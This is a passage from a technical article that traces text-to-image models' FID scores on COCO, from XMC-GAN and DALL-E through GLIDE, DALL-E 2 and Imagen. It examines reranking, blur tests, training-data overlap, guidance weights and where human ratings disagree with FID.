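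- The small XMC-GAN scored between 11 and 12 in TensorFlow, while DM-GAN scored 24.24 with the official TensorFlow code. The full model should do better than the small one, so the lead is probably at least 12 points.
- Zhang, Koh and colleagues computed SD-GAN's FID themselves, from images its developers had shared, and got 29.35. If they used the same code as for XMC-GAN, the lead there is 20 points.
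- On a second set of captions for COCO photographs, transcripts of spoken descriptions about four times as long as the usual captions, XMC-GAN scored 14.12. The previous best was 48.70, from a model that also used the speakers' mouse movements.

The uncertainty over the code amounts to a few FID points, so 9.33 is an unreliable measure of how close XMC-GAN's images came to real photographs. But the drop from 24.70 is too large for that uncertainty to explain.

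### Trained on COCO, with help from other data

XMC-GAN counts as a COCO-trained model, but it also used BERT, which was pretrained on ordinary text, and VGG-19, which was pretrained on ImageNet. AttnGAN had already used outside data, building the image half of its matching network on an Inception-v3 trained on ImageNet.

In the ablation, adding the VGG loss to the sentence and word losses lowered FID by about 3 points, and adding it to all the other losses lowered it by about 1. Part of that gain could be specific to FID. The Inception network used to compute FID was also trained on ImageNet, so matching VGG's features may lower FID more than the images' appearance would justify. But the VGG loss also raised the share of images in which a detector found the captioned object from 52% to 59%, and the detector doesn't use Inception.

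BERT's share of the improvement is unknown because the XMC-GAN paper reports no version without it. Seshadri and Ravindran count more than 111 million parameters for XMC-GAN, including its text encoder, compared with 31 million for DM-GAN and 21 million for DF-GAN. The standard BERT alone has about 110 million, so the total is a poor guide to the size of the image generator.

All of XMC-GAN's captioned training images still came from COCO. The DALL-E paper followed a few weeks later, and GLIDE, OpenAI's diffusion model, almost a year later. The fall to 9.33 therefore did not come from zero-shot scoring, web-scale training data or diffusion.

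The drop also came from a single model, and other COCO-trained GANs did not catch up quickly. Seshadri and Ravindran's GAN, presented in October 2021, scored 23.22 with the TensorFlow code, and DF-GAN's published score in 2022 was 19.32.

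## DALL-E: the first large zero-shot score, February 2021

A few weeks after XMC-GAN, OpenAI published a paper on DALL-E, a far larger model that had not been trained on COCO's captions. Its FID on COCO was about 27.5, slightly worse than GANs from 2019 and 2020 and about 18 points behind XMC-GAN. This score began a second series, for large models tested zero-shot. In nine out of ten comparisons, human raters preferred DALL-E's images to those of a GAN with almost the same FID.

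### Why OpenAI did not train on COCO

Most earlier researchers kept the dataset fixed and changed the model, with new generator designs, extra losses or object boxes. Ramesh and colleagues asked whether small datasets and models were limiting results. Autoregressive transformers had already done well on text, images and audio when developers scaled up the model, data and computing power together. The team therefore trained a 12-billion-parameter transformer on 250 million image-text pairs from the internet, about 3,000 times the number of images in COCO's training set.

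COCO was a natural test of the idea because the specialised models already had scores on it. If DALL-E had also trained on COCO, a good score could have come from learning what COCO's photographs look like, so it would have been weak evidence about scale.

DALL-E reserves 256 positions for the caption, and most captions leave many of them empty. Ramesh and colleagues filled the gaps with learned padding tokens because this improved results on captions unlike those in the training data, even though it raised the validation loss on Conceptual Captions, a dataset of 3.3 million captioned web images.

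### From caption to image in two stages

A 256×256 colour image consists of 196,608 numbers. A transformer that predicted them one by one would need an enormous amount of memory and would use much of its capacity on tiny differences between neighbouring pixels. DALL-E avoids both problems by compressing the image first.

1. **Image tokens.** An encoder network divides the image into a 32×32 grid and assigns each position one of 8,192 possible tokens. A decoder network learns to rebuild the image from these 1,024 tokens. This stage uses images only.
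2. **The transformer.** The 12-billion-parameter transformer reads up to 256 text tokens followed by the 1,024 image tokens, and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Errors on image tokens get a weight of 7/8 in the loss and errors on text tokens 1/8, because the developers cared mainly about images.

To generate an image, DALL-E takes a caption, samples 1,024 image tokens in order and passes them to the decoder.

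Both stages raise a lower bound on the probability that the model assigns to an image x and its caption y:

ln p(x, y) ≥ E[ln p(x | y, z)] − β · KL(q(y, z | x) ‖ p(y, z))

Here z is the grid of tokens and q is the encoder's distribution over such grids. The first term is high when the decoder rebuilds the image accurately. The KL term penalizes tokens to which the model p gives low probability. In the first stage, p assigns equal probability to all 8,192 tokens, and training adjusts only the encoder and decoder. In the second stage, the encoder and decoder stay fixed while the transformer learns a much better p.

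In the first stage, the encoder has to choose one token out of 8,192. A small change in the encoder usually doesn't change which token is chosen, so training gets no signal. During training, the decoder therefore receives a weighted mixture of tokens, and the weights are gradually concentrated until the mixture is close to a single token.

OpenAI also set β, the weight on the KL penalty, to 6.6 in this stage, which pushes the encoder to use the whole range of tokens. A heavier penalty would normally make reconstructions worse, but here it made them better.

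The transformer trained on 1,024 GPUs for 430,000 updates of 1,024 image-text pairs each. That is about 440 million examples, or fewer than two passes through the data.

### The best of 512 images

For DALL-E's published FID, Ramesh and colleagues generated 512 images per caption and kept the one that best matched the caption according to CLIP, a separate OpenAI network trained to match images with text. That is about 15 million images for 30,000 captions. FID improved clearly as the number of candidates rose to 32, and only slowly after that.

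The GANs in the comparison produced only one image per caption. CLIP does not use the reference photographs, so reranking doesn't tune the images to COCO directly, but it does discard many failures. A later experiment suggests that reranking mostly improves the match with the caption. In *GLIDE*, Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) asked people to compare images from OpenAI's next model with images from DALL-E. Without reranking, people preferred the newer model in 83% of comparisons on caption match and 91% on realism. With DALL-E's images reranked, those figures fell to 71% and 89%.

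### Within two points of the best GAN tested

The DALL-E paper gives no exact FID. It plots FID against the amount of blur and states that DALL-E is within 2 points of the best earlier model, so any specific number quoted for it has been read off the chart. *CogView* (Ding, Yang and colleagues, 2021) gives 27.5 for DALL-E and 26.5 for both DM-GAN and DF-GAN. *CogView2* (Ding, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) also gives 27.5 for DALL-E but 26.0 for the two GANs. A reading error of half a point is harmless unless someone uses these figures to rank the three models.

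Ramesh and colleagues scored all the models on 30,000 captions with the code DM-GAN's developers had released. They cropped the reference photographs to a central square, while most earlier groups had squeezed the whole photograph into a square. The cropping seems to have mattered little, since AttnGAN's score here was close to the one DM-GAN's developers had reported.

The "best earlier model" was the best of only three: AttnGAN, DM-GAN and DF-GAN. XMC-GAN, whose FID of 9.33 had been public since January, was left out. Including it would have widened the gap from 2 points to about 18. A difference in FID code is unlikely to explain all of a gap that large. Ramesh and colleagues may have finished their tests before XMC-GAN appeared.

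DALL-E did much worse on a dataset of bird photographs, where its FID was nearly 40 points behind the best GAN's. "Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation" suggests that zero-shot models are at a disadvantage on specialised datasets, and leaves fine-tuning for later work. COCO is an easier test for such a model because its everyday scenes are much closer to what people post on the internet.

### Why compression costs sharp detail, and the blur test

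Each image token stands for a patch of 8×8 pixels, whose 192 colour values usually take 1,536 bits to store. The token is one choice out of 8,192, which is 13 bits. The decoder can also use neighbouring tokens, but most of the information is lost, and the encoder learns to keep what matters most for rebuilding the picture. Large shapes and colours survive, but the texture of a cat's fur, the writing on a shop front and the thin lines of a drawing are sometimes lost or distorted, even when the tokens come from a real picture and not from the transformer.

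FID is sensitive to such detail. To find out how much this hurt DALL-E's score, Ramesh and colleagues applied a Gaussian filter to both the generated images and the COCO photographs, then recomputed FID. The filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, and a larger radius gives a stronger blur.

Suppose a row of pixels in a photograph of fur alternates between brightness 100 and 140, and DALL-E has generated the same patch as a flat 120. A simple blur could give each pixel a weight of ½ and its two neighbours ¼ each. A pixel of 100 then becomes ¼ × 140 + ½ × 100 + ¼ × 140 = 120, and a pixel of 140 also becomes 120, so the two patches are identical after blurring. The blur would not have hidden the mistake if DALL-E had generated grass of a different colour there.

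With a blur of radius 1, DALL-E had the best FID of the four models, roughly 28.0 against 33.8 for the next best, DF-GAN. Its lead tended to grow with stronger blur. These results suggest that DALL-E's main weakness on FID was fine detail, and that it was better than the GANs at the overall content of a scene.

The blurred comparison is still a test that DALL-E's developers designed around a known weakness of their model. Sharpness is part of image quality, so a model that produces soft images should score worse. The blurred scores are useful for diagnosis but don't belong in the same series as ordinary FID scores.

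The loss of detail also affects how people judge the images. Nichol and colleagues passed their newer model's images through DALL-E's encoder and decoder, which softened them in the same way, and repeated the comparison with reranked DALL-E images. The share of comparisons the newer model won on realism fell from 89% to 72%, or from 87% to 66% with a more cautious sampling setting for DALL-E. So the compression explains a good part, but not all, of DALL-E's deficit against that model.

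### The vote against DF-GAN

Ramesh and colleagues also ran a human comparison with DF-GAN, the GAN they considered the best published. Each model generated one image for each of 1,000 captions. For each pair, five workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk chose the more realistic image and the one that better matched the caption. DALL-E won the majority vote on realism for 90.0% of the captions and on caption match for 93.3%.

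DF-GAN's FID was about one point better than DALL-E's. With 1,000 captions, the sampling error on the raters' vote is only about 2 percentage points either way, so the vote clearly conflicts with the FID ranking.

Judging by the blur test, the likely reason is that DF-GAN, which had trained on COCO, could reproduce the fine texture of its photographs but often malformed the objects. The texture helped its FID. DALL-E's images were soft but showed recognisable things. Part of the margin on caption match must also come from CLIP, which picked DALL-E's image from 512 candidates, while DF-GAN had a single attempt. The vote also used the early version of DF-GAN, not the improved one that later scored 19.32.

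XMC-GAN had also won its human study by a wide margin, but its FID was better too. DALL-E's human evaluation is the first clear case in the COCO series where people saw a large difference that FID did not reflect. If later zero-shot models are at the same disadvantage on FID, their scores understate their improvement over the older GANs.

### COCO photographs in the training data

About 21% of COCO's validation photographs were also in DALL-E's training data, because both datasets drew on the photo archive YFCC100M. To find these photographs, Ramesh and colleagues used a network trained to recognise near-duplicates:

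1. For each COCO validation photograph, they found the most similar training image.
2. They sorted the photographs by how close that match was.
3. They inspected the sorted list by hand and chose a cautious cut-off, so that few true duplicates would slip through.

Removing the flagged photographs made no significant difference to FID, for DALL-E or for the GANs.

The check is weaker than it looks. The flagged photographs are probably a fairly typical fifth of COCO, so removing them barely changes the mean and covariance of the reference set. If DALL-E had learned something about COCO's general look from them, it would still benefit when scored against the rest.

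The overlap with COCO is unlikely to have changed FID noticeably. About 8,500 of DALL-E's 250 million training images were COCO photographs, or one in 29,000, and the model was trained on each pair fewer than twice on average, with text from the web instead of COCO's captions. The many other YFCC100M photographs in the training data probably helped more, because they share COCO's amateur style, but a zero-shot test allows training on similar photographs from elsewhere.

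### CogView, May 2021

CogView, from Tsinghua University and Alibaba, closely resembles DALL-E. It also turns an image into a 32×32 grid of tokens, each with 8,192 possible values, and trains a transformer on text and image tokens together. It is smaller, with 4 billion parameters and 30 million image-text pairs for training. It takes Chinese text, so its developers machine-translated COCO's captions before testing it.

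CogView's FID was 27.1, or 19.4 after a blur of radius 1. Ding and colleagues improved the results by generating 60 images per caption and keeping the best one. To choose it, they fine-tuned CogView to write captions for images, then picked the image for which it gave the original caption the highest probability. This gave a better FID than choosing with CLIP, although CLIP gave a better Inception Score.

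They then raised the contrast of all the images by a factor of 1.5. Their results table has no score without that step. Gafni and colleagues scored CogView without reranking in 2022 and got an FID of 32.20. The five-point difference could come from the reranking, the contrast or the FID code.

The table shows FID at each blur radius. Ding and colleagues read the figures for the first four models from OpenAI's chart. The last row is from *LAFITE*, in which Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested their own zero-shot GAN in the same way.

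| Model | No blur | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 4 | Radius 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnGAN | 35.2 | 44.0 | 72.0 | 108.0 | 100.0 |
| DM-GAN | 26.5 | 39.0 | 73.0 | 119.0 | 112.3 |
| DF-GAN | 26.5 | 33.8 | 55.9 | 91.0 | 97.0 |
| DALL-E | 27.5 | 28.0 | 45.5 | 83.5 | 85.0 |
| CogView | 27.1 | 19.4 | 13.9 | 19.4 | 23.6 |
| LAFITE | 26.94 | 22.97 | 18.70 | 15.72 | 14.79 |

CogView appears to be 8.6 points better than DALL-E at radius 1 and more than 30 points better at radius 2. Ding and colleagues guess at four causes: more stable training, their method of choosing images, the cartoons and computer graphics in DALL-E's training data, and longer training. CogView did train on about 1.7 times as many tokens, based on the batch sizes and step counts in the two papers.

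But the pattern in the table is suspicious. All four models that OpenAI scored get much worse with blur and end at 85 or more. The two that other groups scored improve with blur, and their FID never rises above its unblurred value. Even a weak baseline in the LAFITE paper improves from 56.36 without blur to 37.28 at radius 8. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI applied the filter differently, although Ding and colleagues write that they followed the same setting and used the same FID code. Comparisons within OpenAI's four rows are sound, but CogView and DALL-E score about the same without blur, and the gap between them after blurring may be mostly a difference in procedure.

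Human judgments again disagreed with FID. Ding and colleagues asked 59 evaluators to pick the best of five images for each of 50 COCO captions. Four images came from AttnGAN, DM-GAN, DF-GAN and CogView, and the fifth was the real photograph passed through CogView's tokenizer. The evaluators chose the photograph 59.53% of the time, CogView 37.02%, and the three GANs together about 3%. About half of CogView's images had gone through an extra sharpening and enlarging step that its FID score does not include, which favored CogView somewhat in the vote. Still, the GANs' share was very small, given that two of them had slightly better FID scores than CogView.

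### Is DALL-E's FID 27.5 or 17.89?

Later papers disagree about DALL-E's score by far more than the error in reading a chart.

| Source | DALL-E's FID | DALL-E's Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, CogView, 2021 | 27.5 | 17.9 |
| Zhou and colleagues, LAFITE, 2021 | 27.50 | 17.90 |
| Nichol and colleagues, GLIDE, 2021 | about 28 | not given |
| Gafni and colleagues, Make-A-Scene, 2022 | 34.60 | not given |
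| Ding and colleagues, CogView2, 2022 | 27.5 | 17.9 |
| Google's results table for Imagen, 2022 | 17.89 | not given |

The FID of 34.60 almost certainly belongs to a different model from OpenAI's. Gafni and colleagues trained their own version of DALL-E, with 4 billion parameters and a different tokenizer, and scored it without reranking.

The FID of 17.89 is probably a copying error. Three earlier or contemporary tables give DALL-E an Inception Score of 17.9, which the LAFITE table lists directly beside the FID of 27.50. Taking the number from the wrong column, or reading the wrong curve in OpenAI's chart, would give a figure like 17.89. The difference of 0.01 could come from a separate reading of the curve.

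The alternative, a new measurement, is unlikely because OpenAI had not released the full model when CogView's developers wanted to test it, so outsiders could not simply generate new images. OpenAI's own figure, in the GLIDE table, is about 28. Ramesh co-wrote the GLIDE paper, so its table is the best authority on what the original chart shows.

Plotting DALL-E at the mistaken 17.89 makes it look about nine points better than CogView and the zero-shot GAN LAFITE, and shrinks its gap to GLIDE (12.24) from about 15 points to less than 6. With the correct figure of about 27.5, zero-shot scores stay close to 27 from February to November 2021 and then drop sharply in December.

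## GLIDE and DALL-E 2: diffusion models scored zero-shot, December 2021 to April 2022

GLIDE, an OpenAI diffusion model, achieved a zero-shot FID of 12.24 in December 2021, compared with about 27.5 for DALL-E. In April 2022, DALL-E 2 lowered the best zero-shot score to 10.39. For both models, OpenAI chose the guidance weight, a sampling setting, to minimise FID. Human raters preferred GLIDE images made at twice that weight.

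### From noise to a captioned image

Gallon, Jentzen and von Wurstemberger (2024), in *An overview of diffusion models for generative artificial intelligence*, describe a diffusion model as a pair of processes. The forward process adds noise to a picture in small steps until only noise is left. The backward process, which a neural network learns, removes the noise again. Each training example works like this:

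1. Pick an image x, its caption and a random noise level.
2. Mix the image with random noise ε to get z = αx + σε, where α and σ depend on the noise level.
3. Give the network z, the noise level and the caption, and penalise the squared difference between its prediction of ε and the true ε.

Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.5, on a scale from −1 for black to 1 for white. With α = 0.8, σ = 0.6 and a noise value of 1, the noisy pixel is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.0. If the network predicts a noise value of 0.9, the estimate of the original pixel is (1.0 − 0.6 × 0.9) / 0.8 = 0.575. To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise, estimates every pixel this way, moves a small step towards the estimates and repeats.

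### Classifier-free guidance

A diffusion model that samples in this plain way often follows its caption loosely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, proposed a remedy that needs only a small change to training. For a fraction of the training examples, the developers blank out the caption, so that the same network learns to predict noise both with and without one. At each step, the sampler combines the prediction with the caption (conditional) and the one without it (unconditional), using the guidance weight w:

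guided prediction = w × conditional + (1 − w) × unconditional

A weight of 1 means no guidance.

Suppose the caption in the example is "a snowy street", and the network's estimate of the pixel is 0.425 without the caption and 0.575 with it, a difference of 0.15. A weight of 1.5 multiplies that difference by 1.5 and gives 0.425 + 0.225 = 0.65, and a weight of 3 gives 0.875. A weight of 4.5 gives 1.1, which is above 1, the value for white. In the Imagen paper, *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, Saharia, Chan and colleagues attribute the garish colours of strongly guided images to such out-of-range values.

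Ho and Salimans write the formula as (1 + w) × conditional − w × unconditional, so their weight of 0.5 equals 1.5 in the first convention, which all weights below follow.

The usual explanation of why guidance improves the caption match is that it approximately samples images x for a caption c in proportion to

p(x|c) × [p(x|c) / p(x)]^(w − 1)

The ratio in brackets measures how much more likely an image is with the caption than without it. By Bayes' rule it is proportional to p(c|x), the probability of the caption given the image, so a high weight favours images that make the caption very likely.

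The same formula explains the loss of variety. Suppose half of the photographs captioned "a bicycle" show a bicycle that fills the frame, and half show a street with a bicycle against a wall. The caption makes the first kind of picture 600 times more likely than it is among photographs in general, and the second kind only 100 times. At w = 1 the model produces them equally often. At w = 1.5 the close-up's share is √6 / (√6 + 1), or 71%. At w = 3 it is 36/37, or 97%, so every picture clearly shows a bicycle but almost none are street scenes.

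Real models don't follow this formula exactly. Ho and Salimans point out that the difference between two network predictions is not in general the gradient of any classifier. *Guidance as Variance Matching* (Backour, Lukoianov and colleagues, 2026) offers another account, in which the network's predictions vary too little and guidance restores the missing variance. Variety still falls in this account, because the network makes similar errors on similar noisy inputs, and guidance amplifies these errors and pushes neighbouring samples towards the same result. This loss of variety is well documented. In *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026), raising the guidance weight from 3.5 to 7.5 in Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open diffusion model, lowered two measures of variety.

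FID penalises lost variety, so the score depends on the guidance weight. Ho and Salimans measured this effect on a 128×128 ImageNet model that generates images from class labels instead of captions.

| Guidance weight | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no guidance) | 7.27 | 82 |
| 1.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 1.5 | 2.98 | 208 |
| 3.0 | 15.93 | 377 |
| 5.0 | 21.53 | 421 |

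A little guidance cuts FID by two thirds, presumably because it removes many malformed images while reducing variety only slightly. With more guidance, FID rises steeply, while the Inception Score, which does not measure variety within a class, keeps improving.

### What OpenAI built

GLIDE's base model produces 64×64 images and has 3.5 billion parameters, about 1.2 billion of them in the part that encodes the caption. A second model, with 1.5 billion parameters, enlarges the images to 256×256. Both work directly on pixels, so GLIDE avoids the tokenizer that made DALL-E lose fine detail. OpenAI trained GLIDE on the same 250 million image-text pairs as DALL-E, with roughly the same compute. Because the base model is smaller and its images are tiny, training covered about 5 billion examples, compared with about 440 million for DALL-E. OpenAI then fine-tuned the base model with 20% of the captions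 blanked out, to make classifier-free guidance possible.

GLIDE and DALL-E are unusually easy to compare within the zero-shot series because they used the same training data, the same amount of computing power and the same centre-cropping of the reference photographs. The fall in FID from about 27.5 for DALL-E to 12.24 for GLIDE must therefore come mostly from the method.

Guidance raised GLIDE's realism scores more than increasing the model's size did. Nichol and colleagues also trained a version with 300 million parameters and had people compare images from both sizes, with and without guidance. They converted the votes into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Guidance raised the small model's realism score by 160 points and the large model's by 157. Without guidance, making the model more than ten times larger raised the score by 108 points.

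GLIDE has no published unguided FID at 256 pixels, but a similar model does. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) introduced the design behind Stable Diffusion, and its text-to-image model scored 23.31 on COCO zero-shot without guidance and 12.63 with a guidance weight of 1.5. The unguided score is a few points better than DALL-E's. If GLIDE behaved similarly, most of the December 2021 drop came from guidance, a change to the sampler that any diffusion model could adopt.

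### A score from a setting nobody would use

Nichol and colleagues say they used a guidance weight of 1.5 for the FID of 12.24 because it gave the best score. When they asked people to compare images made at different weights, 3.0 did best. Images at 3.0 scored 171 Elo points higher than unguided images on realism and 217 higher on caption match, which correspond to winning about 73% and 78% of comparisons. The sample images in the paper use 3.0, and the human comparisons with DALL-E probably do too.

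The results table in the latent diffusion paper lists GLIDE's 12.24 with a weight of 3, so a reader would wrongly conclude that GLIDE reached its best FID at the setting people liked. The paper also uses different weights for the latent diffusion model's own score (1.5) and its sample images (10).

A more recent model shows how large the gap can be. Backour and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium at many guidance weights. FID was best, at 13.40, with a weight of 1.6, and was 20.58 at the published default of 4.5. In a blind vote with 41 raters, images at the FID-optimal weight came last of seven settings. They rated 174 Elo points below images at a weight of 4.14, which had an FID of 20.15. That difference implies that raters would prefer the images with the worse FID in about 73% of direct comparisons.

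Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, found the same conflict across models. They generated images for 100 COCO captions with three versions of Stable Diffusion, each at guidance weights of 3, 6 and 9, and had people rank the nine results. The ranking by COCO FID had a correlation of −0.900 with the human ranking. They suspect the guidance weight is the cause, since high weights give vivid images that people like but that look less like COCO's snapshots. The study covers only three closely related models, so it can't show that FID ranks unrelated models backwards. XMC-GAN had beaten its rivals on both FID and human votes.

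For a trend line, tuning the weight has three consequences:

- **The knob is new.** Most of the GANs had no equivalent setting that their developers tuned for FID, so part of the step from 2020 to 2022 reflects the ability to choose the best point on a curve. The gain is still real, because guidance also made images better in people's eyes.
- **The line describes the closest match to COCO that a model can reach.** That is a consistent quantity if every developer tunes the weight, but it isn't the quality of the images people would choose to make. At the settings people prefer, the FID of GLIDE would be worse and its images better.
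- **Small differences between diffusion models become hard to read.** A group that searches more finely, or is willing to go to a lower weight, can gain points without improving its model.

With 30,000 images, the sampling error in FID is about a tenth of a point, so picking the best of a dozen guidance weights improves the score by almost nothing through chance.

Practitioners know about the mismatch. *Greedy Growing Enables High-Resolution Pixel-Based Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that people typically set the guidance weight by looking at images. Replacing FID with an automatic score that predicts human preference doesn't solve the problem. *Guidance Matters* (2026) found that two common ones, HPSv2 and ImageReward, are strongly biased towards large weights.

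### The check for overlapping photographs

GLIDE's training data contained the same COCO validation photographs as DALL-E's. When Nichol and colleagues removed every validation image that resembled a training image, the reference set shrank by 21% and FID rose from 12.24 to 12.89. They think the smaller reference set could explain most of the rise, because FID is biased upwards when computed from fewer images.

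The 0.65-point rise is consistent with sample-size bias. If that bias accounts for all of the 6.09 that real COCO photographs score, removing a fifth of the reference set would add about 0.7 points. If it accounts for only part, the predicted rise is smaller and something else must contribute. The same filter later raised DALL-E 2's score by 0.48. Whatever the cause, the overlap matters little next to a 15-point improvement over DALL-E.

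### GLIDE against DALL-E, with handicaps

Nichol and colleagues collected 1,000 judgements for each question comparing GLIDE with DALL-E, and counted a tie as half a win. They handicapped GLIDE in two steps, first by reranking only DALL-E's images with CLIP, then by also blurring GLIDE's images with DALL-E's tokenizer. They ran each test at two temperatures for DALL-E, where the lower one makes it favor likelier tokens. The table shows how often GLIDE won.

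| Setting | DALL-E's temperature | Realism | Caption match |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reranking | 1.0 | 91% | 83% |
| No reranking | 0.85 | 84% | 80% |
| DALL-E reranked | 1.0 | 89% | 71% |
| DALL-E reranked | 0.85 | 87% | 69% |
| DALL-E reranked, GLIDE blurred | 1.0 | 72% | 63% |
| DALL-E reranked, GLIDE blurred | 0.85 | 66% | 61% |

GLIDE won every comparison, and with 1,000 votes the sampling error is only about 3 points, so even 61% is a clear win. Here the human votes and the FID scores rank the two models in the same order.

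### DALL-E 2: a prior and a decoder

GLIDE goes straight from caption to image. Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, split the task in two with the help of CLIP, which turns images and texts into vectors ("embeddings") and places matching pairs close together. Their model, which the paper calls unCLIP and which most people know as DALL-E 2, works as follows:

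1. CLIP turns the caption into a text embedding.
2. A network called the prior generates an image embedding, the vector CLIP might assign to a picture that fits the caption.
3. A diffusion model called the decoder, with the 3.5-billion-parameter design of GLIDE, produces a 64×64 image from that embedding and the caption.
4. Two further diffusion models enlarge the image to 256×256 and then 1024×1024. The FID test uses the 256×256 version.

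DALL-E 2 models the probability of an image x given a caption y as P(x|y) = P(x|z, y) × P(z|y), where z is the image's embedding. The prior, P(z|y), determines the image's content and style, and the decoder, P(x|z, y), fills in what the embedding doesn't specify.

CLIP's text embeddings are already close to the embeddings of matching images, so the researchers used small models to test whether the prior could be skipped. Feeding text embeddings to a decoder trained on image embeddings gave an FID of 16.55. A decoder trained on text embeddings scored 9.16, and the full system with a prior scored 7.99. People preferred the full system to the decoder trained on text embeddings in 57% of comparisons for realism and 53% for caption match, so the prior's benefit was modest.

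The paper describes two versions of the prior. The autoregressive prior compresses the embedding to 319 numbers, rounds each to one of 1,024 levels and predicts them one after another. The diffusion prior removes noise from a random vector, makes two candidates and keeps the one that better matches the text embedding. On COCO, the diffusion prior had an FID of 10.39 and the autoregressive prior 10.63, both with a decoder guidance weight of 1.25. Without the flagged COCO photographs, the scores were 10.87 and 11.08. A gap of about 0.2 is too small to show which prior is better, but the diffusion prior also did better with human raters and took less computing power to train.

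These scores are for the research model. OpenAI's public version had a modified architecture and was trained longer on a larger, filtered dataset, and the paper gives no FID for it.

### More variety, but no more realism

Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues repeated the human comparison, this time between DALL-E 2 and GLIDE, and added a question about diversity. Raters saw two grids of 16 images for the same caption and chose the more diverse one. The table shows how often raters chose DALL-E 2, with a margin of error of about 3 points.

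| Prior | Realism | Caption match | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 48.9% | 45.3% | 70.5% |
| Autoregressive | 47.1% | 41.1% | 62.6% |

With the diffusion prior, DALL-E 2 tied with GLIDE on realism, did slightly worse on caption match, and clearly won on diversity. Variety improves FID, so the drop from GLIDE's 12.24 to DALL-E 2's 10.39 probably reflects more varied images rather than more realistic ones.

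This vote again used different images from those behind the FID scores. The researchers chose each model's sampling settings with an automatic predictor of human realism judgements, which they had trained on 15,000 earlier comparisons.

DALL-E 2's images stay varied because guidance acts only on the decoder, after the prior has fixed the main content of the picture. Raising the guidance weight for the caption "A green vase filled with red roses sitting on top of table" made GLIDE's images converge on one camera angle, colour and size, while DALL-E 2's became more realistic but kept their differences. As the weight increased, FID therefore rose much more slowly for DALL-E 2 than for GLIDE. At the weights people prefer, DALL-E 2's lead on FID would be larger than the 1.85 points between the two published scores.

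### COCO-trained GANs still had better scores

Neither GLIDE nor DALL-E 2 had the best FID on COCO when it appeared. XMC-GAN had reached 9.33 in January 2021, and LAFITE, a GAN from November 2021, scored 8.12 when trained on COCO. GLIDE trailed LAFITE by 4.1 points and DALL-E 2 trailed it by 2.3.

This probably doesn't mean that the GANs made better pictures, because training on COCO gives a model an advantage on FID. Nichol and colleagues show images from XMC-GAN and GLIDE side by side for the same COCO captions and judge GLIDE's more realistic, but they didn't have human raters compare the two models.

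GLIDE and DALL-E 2 would not appear as records on a chart of the lowest FID to date that combined all protocols. The records would run from XMC-GAN to LAFITE and then to Make-A-Scene, which reached 7.55 in March 2022 with COCO in its training data.

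## Imagen and Parti: zero-shot scores near 7, May and June 2022

Imagen, a Google diffusion model from May 2022, scored a zero-shot FID of 7.27. It was the first zero-shot model to beat the best score of any COCO-trained model, Make-A-Scene's 7.55. A month later, *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (Yu, Xu et al., 2022) reported 7.23 for Parti, an autoregressive model from another Google team. These scores are close to those of real COCO photographs, so FID could show little further improvement. People still saw clear differences between models on harder captions.

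### How Imagen works

GLIDE's text encoder and CLIP, which DALL-E 2 used, were both trained on image-text pairs. Imagen encodes captions with T5-XXL, a language model that Google had trained on about 800 gigabytes of web text and no images. The encoder has 4.6 billion parameters, more than Imagen's three diffusion models combined, and turns a caption into a sequence of vectors, roughly one per word. Saharia and colleagues kept the encoder's weights fixed while training Imagen on images, so they could compute the vectors for each caption once and store them. The large encoder therefore added almost no computation to training.

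Three diffusion models then produce the image, all of them guided by the caption's vectors:

1. A base model with 2 billion parameters generates a 64×64 image.
2. A model with 600 million parameters enlarges it to 256×256, the size used for FID.
3. A model with 400 million parameters enlarges it to 1024×1024.

An enlarging model trained only on clean small images tends to reproduce flaws in the base model's output. Saharia and colleagues therefore added a random amount of noise to the small images during training and gave the model the noise level as an input. The enlarging models learned to rely less on individual pixels and more on the caption, which improved both FID and how well the images matched their captions.

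Imagen also introduced dynamic thresholding, which handles the out-of-range pixel values that strong guidance produces. Simply clipping every value to the range from −1 (black) to 1 (white) avoids blank images, but a pixel at 1.1 and its neighbour at 1.2 both become 1, so bright areas lose detail. Dynamic thresholding instead finds a value s at each step such that, for example, 99.5% of the pixels lie between −s and s. If s is above 1, it clips the pixels to that range and divides them all by s. With s = 1.25, the two pixels become 0.88 and 0.96, so they remain distinct.

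Dynamic thresholding matters most at high guidance weights. On COCO, its FID was similar to or better than that of simple clipping, and it more clearly improved how well images matched their captions. It probably did little for the base model's contribution to the FID of 7.27, because Saharia and colleagues used a guidance weight of only 1.35 for that model.

### A record by 0.28 points

Imagen trained on about 860 million image-text pairs, about 460 million from Google's internal datasets and 400 million from LAION-400M, a public collection of web images. According to the conference version of the paper by Saharia and colleagues, 400 million of the internal pairs came from FIT400M, a cleaned set of web images with their alt text. The base model trained on about 5 billion examples, or six passes through the data. GLIDE's base model trained on about as many, so Imagen's 5-point lead over GLIDE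 did not come from a longer run.

For the FID test, Saharia and colleagues generated one image per caption, without reranking, and used the full validation set as the reference. They set the guidance weight to 1.35 for the base model and 8.0 for the first enlarging model. The second weight can be much higher because the small image already fixes the composition, and the enlarging model's FID kept improving up to a weight of around 7 to 10. Adding no noise to the small image at sampling time gave the best FID, but the team generally added some for their best-looking samples.

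Imagen's lead of 0.28 over Make-A-Scene is too small to establish which model was better, because the two groups computed FID separately. It is much clearer that zero-shot models had caught up with COCO-trained ones. Just 15 months earlier, DALL-E had trailed the best COCO-trained score by about 18 points.

### Imagen against real photographs

Saharia and colleagues also compared Imagen with COCO's photographs, using 200 captions from the validation set. Raters saw an Imagen picture and the original photograph for the same caption and chose the more photorealistic one. In a separate task, they saw one image with its caption and rated whether the caption described it accurately, with "yes" scored as 100, "somewhat" as 50 and "no" as 0.

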